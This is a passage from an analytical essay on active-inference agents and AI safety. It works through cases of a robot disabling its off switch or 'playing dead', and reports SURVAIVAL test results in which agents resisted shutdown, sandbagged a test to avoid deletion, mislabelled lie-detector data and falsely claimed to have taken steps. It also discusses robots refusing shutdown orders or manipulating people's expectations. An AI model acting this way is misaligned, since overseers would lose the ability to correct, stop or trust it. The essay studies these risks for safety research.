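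Whether the agent goes to the cue still depends on its preferences. If its preferred probabilities are 0.90 for cheese, 0.02 for a shock and 0.04 for each arrow, going straight to the left scores 2.009 nats and going to the cue scores 2.526. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the lower score, so it enters the trap and loses all its empowerment. If it could plan both steps and wait for the arrow before choosing a side, going to the cue and then to the cheese would score 2.631 in total, while going left first would score at least 3.3. With a longer horizon, the agent therefore seeks information for the control it brings as well as for its own sake. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that prefers to see the same thing twice would choose the trap.

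Wilson and colleagues call the three empowerment scores low, intermediate and high "agency phenotypes", but the same agent gets all three in different places, so empowerment describes the situation at least as much as the agent. They say that under a stricter measure that takes preferences into account, a cheese-loving agent would always have zero empowerment, because it would only ever choose the cue and then the cheese.

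The experiment also sets the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions to the true values, so the control it believes it has equals the control it could have in principle. An agent with a wrong model could believe it has a lot of control when it has none, and the experiment doesn't show how fast a learning agent would correct this mistake.

The scores also depend on how the programmer codes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, each observation combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue, giving 24 possible observations. Left and right then look different from the start, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything about the cheese. Turner and colleagues also point out that, for some states, empowerment depends on whether one looks an odd or an even number of steps ahead, and that it can miss an agent's control over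 what happens along the way.

A score in bits also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. A robot that can turn a lamp any of eight colours has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone with a single switch that cuts off a city's electricity has 1 bit.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about governance. They suggest that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, that agents with some empowerment also respond to direct controls and changes to their preferences, and that highly empowered agents need social norms or other influences that work through their models. They didn't test any of these controls on an agent. Taken literally, the proposal would also require different controls at the start of the maze and at the cue, because the agent's empowerment differs between the two.

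### An agent that can disable its off switch

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) observe in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that under nearly all definitions of power, a power-seeking AI will avoid shutdown, since it has no power if it can't act. They add that an AI that sought power in other ways but didn't resist shutdown could probably do only limited damage, because people would switch it off once they noticed.

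Suppose a robot has a task, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish. It can tell exactly which outcome has occurred, and its preferred probabilities are 0.70 for "done", 0.25 for "undone" and 0.05 for "off". The two options score

$$G(\text{leave}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.70} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} = 0.983, \qquad G(\text{disable}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.70} = 0.357.$$

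The robot prefers to disable the switch. It disables it 65 percent of the time when it samples its policy with $\gamma = 1$, and almost always when $\gamma = 10$.

The robot disables the switch even when it doesn't prefer being on with its task undone to being off. That preference, which might look like a built-in desire to survive, can be removed by giving "undone" and "off" a preferred probability of 0.15 each. Leaving the switch then scores 0.434, and disabling it still scores 0.357. The difference is much smaller than before, and the robot now disables the switch only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reason Omohundro gives for a chess robot to resist being switched off.

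A designer might still add a preference for staying on, for instance to make an expensive robot look after itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly rewarding a means to a goal can go wrong. In its example, an agent can reach a valuable final state only through an unpleasant intermediate one. After reaching the final state, it has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer gives even a small reward for reaching the intermediate state, the agent's best strategy can be to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result for the designer. A robot rewarded for staying charged might similarly never leave its charger.

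Suppose the robot now plans over a longer horizon. It can deliver one parcel an hour, and "done" means it has delivered that hour's parcel. After the first hour, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off for good. Disabling the switch would take the whole first hour, so the robot would miss a delivery. With the original preferences, the scores are as follows.

| Planning horizon | Keep delivering | Disable the switch first |
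|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.357 | 1.386 |
| 2 hours | 1.340 | 1.743 |
| 3 hours | 2.323 | 2.100 |

The robot leaves the switch alone if it plans one or two hours ahead and disables it if it plans three. Its preferences and its model are the same in all three cases. A short horizon can therefore prevent resistance when resisting has an immediate downside, but not when the robot can disable the switch and do its task in the same step, as in the earlier example.

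### Making shutdown as good as success

Making the robot like being off as much as finishing stops it from disabling the switch in the original one-step example, but only because the chance of shutdown there happens to be 50 percent. Suppose "done" and "off" each have a preferred probability of 0.475 and "undone" has 0.05. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.051 and disabling it scores 0.744, so the robot, which picks the lower score, leaves it alone.

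| Chance of shutdown | Score with "done" 0.70, "off" 0.05 | Score with "done" and "off" 0.475 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.357 | 0.744 |
| 10% | 0.295 | 0.419 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 2.407 | 0.419 |
| 100% | 2.996 | 0.744 |

If shutdown is less likely than the robot prefers, it gains by making shutdown more likely. If the chance of shutdown is 10 percent, the robot could lower its score from 0.419 to 0.051 by behaving badly enough to raise the chance to 50 percent. If its overseers have firmly decided to switch it off, the robot gains by damaging the switch so that it works only half the time. Even the first robot would rather have a 10 percent chance of shutdown than none.

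Researchers had already found a similar problem in agents that maximise utility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) studies corrigibility, the property of not resisting when authorised people try to change an agent's goals or switch it off. It lists five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. One is that the agent should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and another is that it should have no incentive to make them press it. The robot with equal preferences breaks the first of these when shutdown is too likely and the second when shutdown is too unlikely.

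Holtman's example is a simulated agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. It can build electric cars instead, or give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. In one set of simulations, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 points and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. Of the values tested, 2 was the only one at which it didn't lobby.

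For a utility maximiser, a designer can at least aim for this exact balance. Holtman, building on work by Stuart Armstrong, has the agent calculate the necessary correction itself when someone presses the button, and proves that the method works in a large class of simplified worlds without hostile forces. An active-inference agent makes the problem harder. If $q$ is the chance of shutdown and the robot otherwise finishes its task, its score is

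$$G(q) = -\ln g_{\text{done}} + q\ln\frac{g_{\text{done}}}{g_{\text{off}}} - \mathrm{H}(q),$$

where $\mathrm{H}(q)$ is the entropy of the two outcomes. Equal preferences remove the middle term, and a utility maximiser would then be indifferent. The entropy term remains, however, and because it is curved while the middle term is a straight line, no choice of preferred probabilities can make the score the same for every $q$. A designer could exclude uncertainty about the switch from the information the agent values, but the agent would then be minimising a modified objective.

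Random choice adds to the danger. With equal preferences and a 50 percent chance of shutdown, a robot that samples its policy with $\gamma = 1$ disables the switch one time in three, even though leaving it alone has a much better score. With $\gamma = 10$, it does so about one time in a thousand.

Making shutdown the best outcome would remove the incentive to resist it, but Gunter and colleagues point out that such an agent tends to switch itself off instead of doing anything useful. They also describe "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. They prove that near-optimal agents that reliably shut down will still do so after a small enough change in their environment, provided they don't play dead. If an agent does play dead, an arbitrarily small change can make it unsafe.

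Playing dead is a particular worry for agents with preferences over observations, because they may be able to produce the observation they prefer without the state it normally indicates. A planner might, for example, light a candle under its own temperature sensor. If the robot recognises "off" by a red light on its control panel, it could turn on the light and keep running. Preferences over hidden states avoid this only if the robot's model distinguishes a real shutdown from a lit panel.

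An agent could also obey every shutdown command and still influence whether anyone gives one. Gunter and colleagues cite a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which also requires the agent to make sure people tell it to shut down whenever continuing would do more harm than good. In later work, Holtman reports a similar gap in an agent that provably meets all five of the 2015 requirements but is still less corrigible than its designer would want. In 2024, Gunter and colleagues still described corrigibility as an open problem.

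## How existing systems measure against the conditions

The robot in the earlier examples could resist shutdown only because its model included an off switch. Most existing active-inference agents solve mazes, play simple games or steer a machine, and their models generally have no variable for an off switch or for anyone who might press it. Nobody designed language models as active-inference agents, but they learn from text that contains many descriptions of off switches and the people who use them.

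### Small planners and robots

Wilson and colleagues' maze agent is a typical small discrete planner. They compare its likelihood and transition tables with the learned world models of reinforcement-learning programs such as TD-MPC2. The agent meets the first condition through its transition table, and the third and fourth by construction. It fails the second because its tables cover positions, cheese and shocks but not the researchers who run the maze. It also fails the fifth because it plans one step ahead in a two-move game.

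Robots need richer models, because a camera image has far too many possible values to list in a table. One solution is to learn the model with a neural network. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses the type of network found in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that trains on futures generated by its own model. The paper finds that a model can encode a signal accurately while observing it and still lose it when predicting the future. A driving agent with this fault would fall short of the first condition, because it might register a brake light and then predict a future in which the car ahead doesn't slow down. The paper also gets several behaviours from one world model by changing the weights on the parts of expected free energy while the program runs, whereas earlier driving systems of this kind produced only one behaviour.

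Physical agents in general are far behind language models. De Vries thinks a team of human toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid football robots, while language models rival experts at writing code. He proposes active inference to close this gap but presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

### AXIOM

A more general active-inference agent comes from Heins and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*. Their program learns simple arcade games from the pixels on the screen within 10,000 steps, without a neural network. Its world model has four parts, each of which sorts what it receives into clusters:

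- The **slot model** groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a shape.
- The **identity model** sorts objects into types, so that what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to the next.
- The **transition model** stores simple patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing.
- The **recurrent model** predicts an object's next pattern of motion and the next reward from the object's type, its distance from the nearest object and the player's action.

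If no existing cluster explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge clusters in the recurrent model. The first time AXIOM loses points because a ball hits the bottom of the screen, it may store this as a single event at one spot. Merging several such events produces the general rule that AXIOM loses points wherever a ball hits the bottom edge.

AXIOM chooses a move by simulating 64 to 512 possible futures and scoring them by expected free energy, with the game's reward as its preference. Heins and colleagues compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a neural network that learns which moves lead to reward without modelling the game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

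| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

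The full version of AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of the two in Aviate and Jump. Heins and colleagues say it did at least as well as both in every game, but its averages in Cross and Drive are lower than either competitor's. AXIOM used 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. In the games where the competitors had seemed to play no better than chance, they improved with longer training, so the results show that AXIOM learns faster but don't show that it ends up playing better.

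Removing the information term, the part of AXIOM's objective that most distinguishes active inference from ordinary reward-seeking, raised its average score in eight of the ten games. The gain was larger than the variation between runs only in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead the agent into states that are informative but lose points. Preventing AXIOM from merging clusters, by contrast, lowered its score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's success therefore seems to depend more on its object-based model than on its objective.

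AXIOM meets the first condition within its games. Its designers can display the path it expects each object to take under a planned series of moves, in one example 32 steps ahead. It meets the third and fourth conditions because it scores its plans against a reward that the game fixes. Unlike the maze agent, it can add new objects to its model, but only objects that appear on the screen. These include the player's character but not the person who can stop the program, so AXIOM fails the second condition. It also fails the fifth, because people can learn its games in minutes and its designers had to build in the assumption that the world consists of objects with simple motions. They leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work.

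### Active inference beside the leading models

VERSES, the company that developed AXIOM, announced in June 2026 that it would end its AI research because it had too little capital and revenue was too far off (VERSES, 2026). Friston resigned as its chief science officer. The shortage of money makes a larger successor to AXIOM less likely soon, but it doesn't show that the method can't scale.

In an overview of its research, VERSES said that AXIOM's set of games had "direct, strong relevance" to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The overview gives no AXIOM score on that benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, a language model, has since scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its private reasoning from one step to the next. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the median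 human player on 96 percent of levels. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 percent.

Working active-inference agents are therefore far behind the leading AI models in scale and generality. AXIOM learns one simple game at a time, while Astra can work out a new game in fewer moves than most people need and can also write software. The two systems were tested on different games, and Astra is much more expensive to run. Its 99.9 percent score cost about $19,000, whereas AXIOM was timed on a single graphics processor. But generality matters more than running cost for the second and fifth conditions.

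### Are language models passive?

In 2023, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued that generative AI and active-inference agents are fundamentally different, although both use generative models. As *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) summarises their argument, a living thing learns its model by acting for a purpose and predicting what will happen, which grounds its knowledge in experience and gives it a sense that things matter. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and on this view it is passive.

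Kulveit and colleagues replied that the difference was mostly one of degree. They treated training text as the model's perception and its output as its action, since people publish that output, carry out the plans in it and feed it into other software. In their view, language models were atypical active-inference agents because they lacked a fast loop from action back to perception. Developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little of what the old model had caused in the world reached the new one.

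"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" expects the feedback loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects to close in three ways, each faster than the one before. Text written by one model could end up in the next model's training data, developers could train new versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from how people respond. The paper predicts that models would then become more agentic and self-aware, and would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

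The prediction about self-awareness was illustrated with the example of a person watching the feeds from dozens of security cameras and trying to work out which figure is her. Knowing her own hair colour would help, but waving a hand and seeing which figure waves would work much better.

### What tools and reinforcement changed

Much of the loop between action and perception has since closed without any change to the model's weights. Kulveit and colleagues already counted web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of a closed loop. Newer agents go much further. Levine says they browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects. An agent that runs a command reads the result before choosing its next step, so it perceives the effect of its action within seconds.

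*Reason to Play* (2026) describes a case much like the hand-waving example. A reasoning model started an unfamiliar game, told only which actions were available. It listed the coloured squares that might be its own character, moved up, saw the dark blue square respond, and concluded that it was dark blue. The model had also considered that gold might be treasure, but when its character later died after touching a gold object, it inferred that gold was dangerous.

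Language models can also write down their world models. Astra kept notes on ARC-AGI-3 games in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves it planned. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. In *Tycho* (2026), one language-model agent plays a game while another writes and refines a program that predicts it. Such programs are action-conditional models in the strict sense, and a person can read them.

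"Passive" is therefore no longer a good description of language models that work as agents. Pezzulo and colleagues may still be right that nothing matters to these systems the way food matters to an animal, but where a goal comes from makes little difference when assessing risk.

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. This makes agency more likely but weakens the reasoning behind one of the 2023 predictions. Kulveit and colleagues expected models to change the world because doing so would reduce prediction error. Rewarding a model for code that passes its tests reinforces behavior that makes the tests pass, whether or not it also reduces prediction error.

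### How long a task they can finish

The evaluation group METR developed the best-known measure of competence over time, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

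METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks would take about 11 months instead of 21. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets.

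These figures are strong evidence of competence but weaker evidence of planning. An agent can finish an eight-hour task by choosing one sensible step after another, without predicting the whole sequence. Still, longer tasks leave more time for indirect steps, such as acquiring extra computing power. Success on long tasks is also evidence that agents meet the first condition, given the theorem that agents competent at many-step goals must have learned how their actions change the environment.

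### Tests of self-preservation

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tests what agents do when a decision affects their own future. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent with tools a problem that involves the agent itself. The agent learns through its tools how solving the problem will affect it, and the person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks.

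Zhang and colleagues count an agent as self-preserving when it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining instead of doing what the person needs. They make no claim about the agent's intent. They used a language model to judge each conversation and applied fixed rules to the record of tool calls to check whether the agent had taken the necessary step.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs across 15 models, and in 70 percent of those cases the step never happened. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents often hid what they were doing. In 35 percent of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9 percent it claimed to have taken it already.

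Zhang and colleagues identified eight pressures towards self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or a lack of oversight, and every scenario had at least seven of them, so the 26 percent is not an estimate for everyday use. Some of the counted behaviour is also ambiguous. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 percent, but in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which could be reasonable caution.

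The comparisons between scenarios are more informative, because they work like the test of adaptation. Agents labelling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones in 21 percent of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a person. Agents deliberately failed a short test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 percent when it would not. These agents' behaviour depended on what would happen to them, which is good evidence for part of the second condition. The evidence about overseers is less clear. Setting worse consequences for an agent seen protecting itself had no significant effect on how often it blocked the step, although some agents may have known about the oversight and ignored it.

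Other comparisons suggest that agents often protect the task rather than themselves. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when its memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 percent) than when it would remove the agent (51 percent). When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with a milder restriction, agents cited their own fate in 3 percent of all runs, down from 10 percent, but still cited the task in 12 percent.

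This fits Omohundro's argument that an agent may resist shutdown to complete its task, but it also shows a second pattern that his argument doesn't depend on. Neither pattern proves that the agents compared possible futures before acting. The agents may have learned from human writing how characters behave when threatened. An agent that acts out such a character through real tools can still do harm.

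Agents that finish long tasks usually keep a goal long enough to meet the fourth condition, but the goal can come from almost any source. Levine describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not a person.

### Whether the label predicts anything

One could call all these systems active-inference agents, or simply trained policies, meaning rules for choosing actions that training has shaped. The first label adds nothing if the observer may choose the preferences afterwards. Suppose a policy chooses action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ in some situation. Let the agent observe its own action, and set its preferred distribution to $g(a) = p(a)$. Nothing is ambiguous, so

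$$G(a) = -\ln p(a), \qquad Q(a) = \frac{e^{-G(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-G(a')}} = p(a)$$

when $\gamma = 1$. Any policy therefore counts as minimising expected free energy for some choice of preferences.

Calling a system an active-inference agent does let us predict its behavior if we fix its preferences first. Like the two-action chooser, such an agent should sometimes give up reward for useless information, whereas a policy trained only on reward should do so only by mistake. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 gives little sign that it seeks useless information, though a fairer test would check whether an agent gives up reward for information about a task it has already finished.

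Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that models will make the world more predictable is also distinctive. Ordinary training on text doesn't obviously produce this tendency, because the text is already fixed and training can't reward the model for influencing what people wrote. Continuous learning from users might change that. The evidence on self-preservation favours the plainer description. If resistance to shutdown came from a general drive to persist, one would not expect rates to range from 4 to 64 percent, or to differ so much between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which had one of the lowest rates. Differences in training explain this variation more easily.

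In 2023, many people thought language models were passive by nature, and the active-inference view was useful because it drew attention to the missing loop between action and perception. Researchers can now test agents that have this loop, so calling them active-inference agents adds little to what the tests show.

| Condition | Small discrete planner | AXIOM | Language model that only writes text | Language-model agent with tools |
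|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts the consequences of its own actions | Yes, in its transition table | Yes, for objects on the screen | Can describe them, but rarely sees them | Yes, in games and software tasks |
| 2. Model covers itself, its overseers and its situation | No, only its position in the maze | No, only the character it controls | Has read about them | Partly: some agents act differently when a decision affects them |
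| 3. Compares predicted consequences with a goal | Yes, by construction | Yes, by construction | Not shown | Sometimes, as its notes and code show |
| 4. Goal stays fixed | Yes, unless it learns its preferences | Yes, the game sets it | Depends on the prompt | Often for the length of a task |
| 5. Planning horizon and competence large enough to matter | No | No | Limited, since people must carry out its plans | Increasingly, with the best evidence from software |

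## Whether readable beliefs and preferences make such agents controllable

Nobody wrote down the goals of the language-model agents that protected themselves in tests, so researchers had to guess them from behaviour. Supporters of active inference think designers could avoid this problem by building programs that store their beliefs and preferences explicitly. Overseers could then read them, use them to predict what the program will do, and edit whatever is wrong.

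### The case for transparency

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make this case most strongly in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. A neural network's knowledge is stored in unlabelled weights, whereas the factors in a generative model have explicit labels, so an auditor can see what each one contributes to a decision. They argue that, at one level, this "dissolves the explainability problem". They also propose extra layers that treat the agent's inferences as data. The agent could then report what it believes and why it acted, with a language model translating the report into plain English.

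*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) adds that a program with explicit beliefs can report how uncertain it is. If a care robot reports only a 55 percent probability that a patient has taken her pills, a nurse knows to check.

An engineer with access to the household robot's preferred distribution, for example, can see whether the robot locks the door every night to keep burglars out or to keep its owner in, and can change that preference. But this assumes that someone wrote the tables by hand and named their entries.

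Learned states don't come with names. When AXIOM adds a cluster to its model, an engineer has to work out what the cluster stands for by looking at which objects it picks out. That is manageable for balls in an arcade game, but a table with 10,000 states and five actions has 500 million transition probabilities. Wen (2025) supports the active-inference approach in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, but considers tables of numbers in complex environments no more transparent than the weights of a neural network.

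In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Anyone can read any entry, but 120 correct answers give no assurance that the next will be correct, because nobody knows of a rule that the entries follow. Overseers need a model whose structure is simple enough to reason about.

Friston and colleagues expect learning to favour such structure, because free energy penalises needless complexity. AXIOM merges similar clusters into general rules, which gives this some support. But the simplest model need not use human categories. If an engineer and a cleaner look alike to a robot's camera and affect its work in the same way, the robot may store one state for both, with no separate state for "overseer".

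Someone would still have to check a plain-English report against the numbers, because the language model that writes it is itself hard to interpret.

The model may also lack some of what overseers need. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that operating limits and safety constraints usually lie outside learned world models. A self-driving car's model might predict that collisions are more common in fog without representing the visibility below which its engineers' safety tests are no longer valid.

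Someone can understand an agent's model and goal completely and still not know what it will do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper that proposes a different design, gives the example of Go, whose rules are a perfect world model of the game and fit on one page of code, although computing the best moves is infeasible. To predict a strong planner's choice, an overseer has to run much the same search. An advantage of the active-inference design is that she could run the agent's own planner and inspect the plan before the agent acts, but she would see only the consequences that the model covers.

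A goal can be readable and still be wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold. It also describes an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases, which could succeed by eliminating all life. In an active-inference agent, this goal might appear as a preferred probability of 0.999 for "no deadly disease". An auditor could read that number and see nothing alarming, because the danger comes from outcomes the designer forgot to list.

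If an agent's program stores preferences separately, changing them doesn't affect its current forecasts, but it can affect what the agent learns later. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four agents learning to navigate a small grid, with strong or weak goals and with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, but they explored less and learned less about how their actions moved them around. An overseer who edits a robot's goals may therefore make its model worse.

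Editing is even harder when the same numbers serve as both forecast and preference. If an engineer corrects the household robot's forecast to show that the owner goes out most nights, the robot will also start trying to make her go out most nights.

### Alignment as fitting another person's model

Da Costa and colleagues build a whole approach to alignment on this sharing of forecasts and goals. In their 2024 paper on aligned agents, which they later revised, they state that in active inference "expectations are preferences". An AI that learned a person's model of the world would therefore also learn what she wants. They define

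$$\text{well-being}(t) = \ln P(d) = -\,\text{harm}(t),$$

where $P$ is the person's generative model and $d$ is the data she has at time $t$. Her well-being is high when what happens to her is what her model makes probable. An AI is aligned with her if its behaviour has high probability under her model. An assistant that does tasks as she intended fits her model of helpful behaviour, while one that acts strangely surprises her.

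The AI would need what Da Costa and colleagues call empathy, meaning beliefs about another agent's mental states. It would infer the other agent's model from what that agent sees and does, and ask questions where it was unsure. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built agents that can represent others whose models are structured differently from their own. The inference is also difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, many combinations of beliefs and goals explain the same behaviour.

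They expect such an agent to be cautious, for two reasons. It seeks to reduce ambiguity, so it may ask what a request means before acting on it. The risk term also steers it away from outcomes with low preferred probability. But the second kind of caution can be weak. Suppose the agent gives a harmful outcome a preferred probability of 1 in 10,000, and a policy would cause it 1 time in 100. The risk is

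$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999} = 0.036 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy is a hundred times more dangerous than the agent prefers, but reducing ambiguity by 0.04 nats would offset this.

### Asimov's laws as free energy

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate how the approach might work with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov used the laws to explore how simple rules fail, and Da Costa and colleagues do not present them as a solution.

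For the First Law, they remove everything from the robot's preferences except the harm $h$ to one person. The score for an action $a$ becomes

$$G(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[P(h \mid a, d)\,\|\,g(h)\right] + \text{ambiguity about } h,$$

where $d$ is now the robot's data and the preferred distribution $g(h)$ might fall exponentially as harm increases. To protect several people, the robot would have a preferred distribution over all their levels of harm together. One option is to treat everyone equally and independently, though Da Costa and colleagues call the choice a complex ethical and societal question.

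This sketch has the matching behaviour described earlier. If "no harm" has a preferred probability of 0.9 and observations are unambiguous, the robot would prefer causing some harm 10 percent of the time, in the preferred proportions, to causing none, which violates the rule that it "may not injure a human being".

The other two laws are supposed to emerge through learning. Disobedience surprises people, and surprise counts as harm, so the robot learns to obey. It also learns to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists. Omohundro uses the same argument to explain why a chess robot would resist being switched off, but this robot's concern for people limits its self-protection.

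The robot would base its planning horizon on its estimate of how far ahead the person plans, so a robot looking after a toddler would plan no further ahead than the toddler does. Da Costa and colleagues recognize this problem and expect it to ease when the robot protects several people, because it would apply the longest of their horizons to everyone.

### Where the definition of well-being fails

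A rock at rest does exactly what everybody expects, so it is very well aligned by the definition above. Da Costa and colleagues raise this example themselves and accept that such alignment doesn't make the rock helpful. The First Law partly answers the problem by requiring the robot to act on a person's well-being instead of merely not surprising her, but it doesn't change how well-being is defined.

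Suppose a woman expects misery, and her model gives a bad day a probability of 0.9 and a good day 0.1. If her well-being is the log probability of her data under this model, it is −0.105 nats on a bad day and −2.303 on a good day, so a robot that minimises her harm should keep her days bad. A defender could reply that the relevant model contains her preferences, not her forecasts. That is the right correction, but it gives up the claim that expectations are preferences. The robot would then need to know her preferred distribution as well as her forecasts, and the probability of her data under her forecasts would no longer measure her well-being.

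The definition also allows manipulation. Suppose another woman expects good days with probability 0.9 but keeps having bad ones. The robot can raise her well-being by 2.197 nats either by making her days better or by persuading her that bad days are normal, and persuading her may take much less effort. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that checking whether people's preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A designer could judge the robot by the woman's model as it was before they met, but *Constructive Alignment* warns that someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term values.

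Da Costa and colleagues concede that empathy alone guarantees neither benevolence nor safety, because a competitor can use a good model of someone to manipulate or deceive them. Even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, as with white lies.

They also accept that the robot would do what makes people better off even when those people order otherwise. Suppose a woman orders the robot to do something, such as shut down, and is 95 percent sure that it will obey. Counting only her surprise at its response, she would experience 0.05 nats of surprise if it obeyed and 3.0 if it refused. If the robot predicts that obeying would harm her by more than the difference, it refuses. If it refuses so often that she expects obedience only half the time, both responses surprise her equally, and the order itself no longer gives the robot a reason to obey.

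Da Costa and colleagues therefore recommend limiting such agents' power to intervene until the agents understand better than any human what benefits people. That is sensible advice, but overseers would need some other means of control in the meantime, and they would have to judge when an agent had met a standard that no human can meet.

They also discuss the possibility that groups of agents might settle, without empathy, into an equilibrium in which each does as well as it can by its own model. Similarly, the bacteria in a person's gut mostly serve her interests without having any model of her. Simulations suggest that populations can reach such equilibria when their members come to share a model, though perhaps only over evolutionary time.

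### Beliefs written in words

Wen proposes to make the tables readable by replacing their numbers with sentences. A transition table becomes statements such as "rotating the pattern turns it clockwise by 90 degrees". The likelihood table, the preferences and the starting beliefs also become text. A language model then reasons about which plan has the lowest expected free energy under each of the two standard formulas, and repeats the analysis until the two agree. Humans at the top pass preferences down through a hierarchy of many such agents.

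A sentence is easier to read than a table of 500 million numbers, but a sentence in a prompt doesn't determine behaviour the way a table entry does. The language model has to interpret the sentence, and may produce sensible reasoning that has little to do with the action it chooses. An engineer would have to edit the sentence and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match. The agreement between the two formulas is a weak check, because they are algebraically equivalent and give the same answer even when both start from the same false belief.

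Wen also claims that the drive to minimise surprise makes agents more willing to accept correction, but a robot with that objective can have good reason to disable its off switch. Wen expects instrumental convergence, with agents hoarding useful knowledge, bargaining for resources and preserving themselves. As a safeguard, Wen proposes that agents must express these aims as extensions of their stated preferences, where humans can see them. This works only if the stated aims are the ones that drive the agents' behaviour.

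Only argument and analogy support the design. Wen reports no experiments but proposes some on puzzles from the ARC benchmark, which would measure, among other things, how agents respond to correction and whether their preferences drift. Wen also lists ways the design might fail. For example, reasoning in language might take too much computation, dangerous strategies might evolve among the agents, and coordinating the agents might create bottlenecks.

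### Gatekeepers for vehicles

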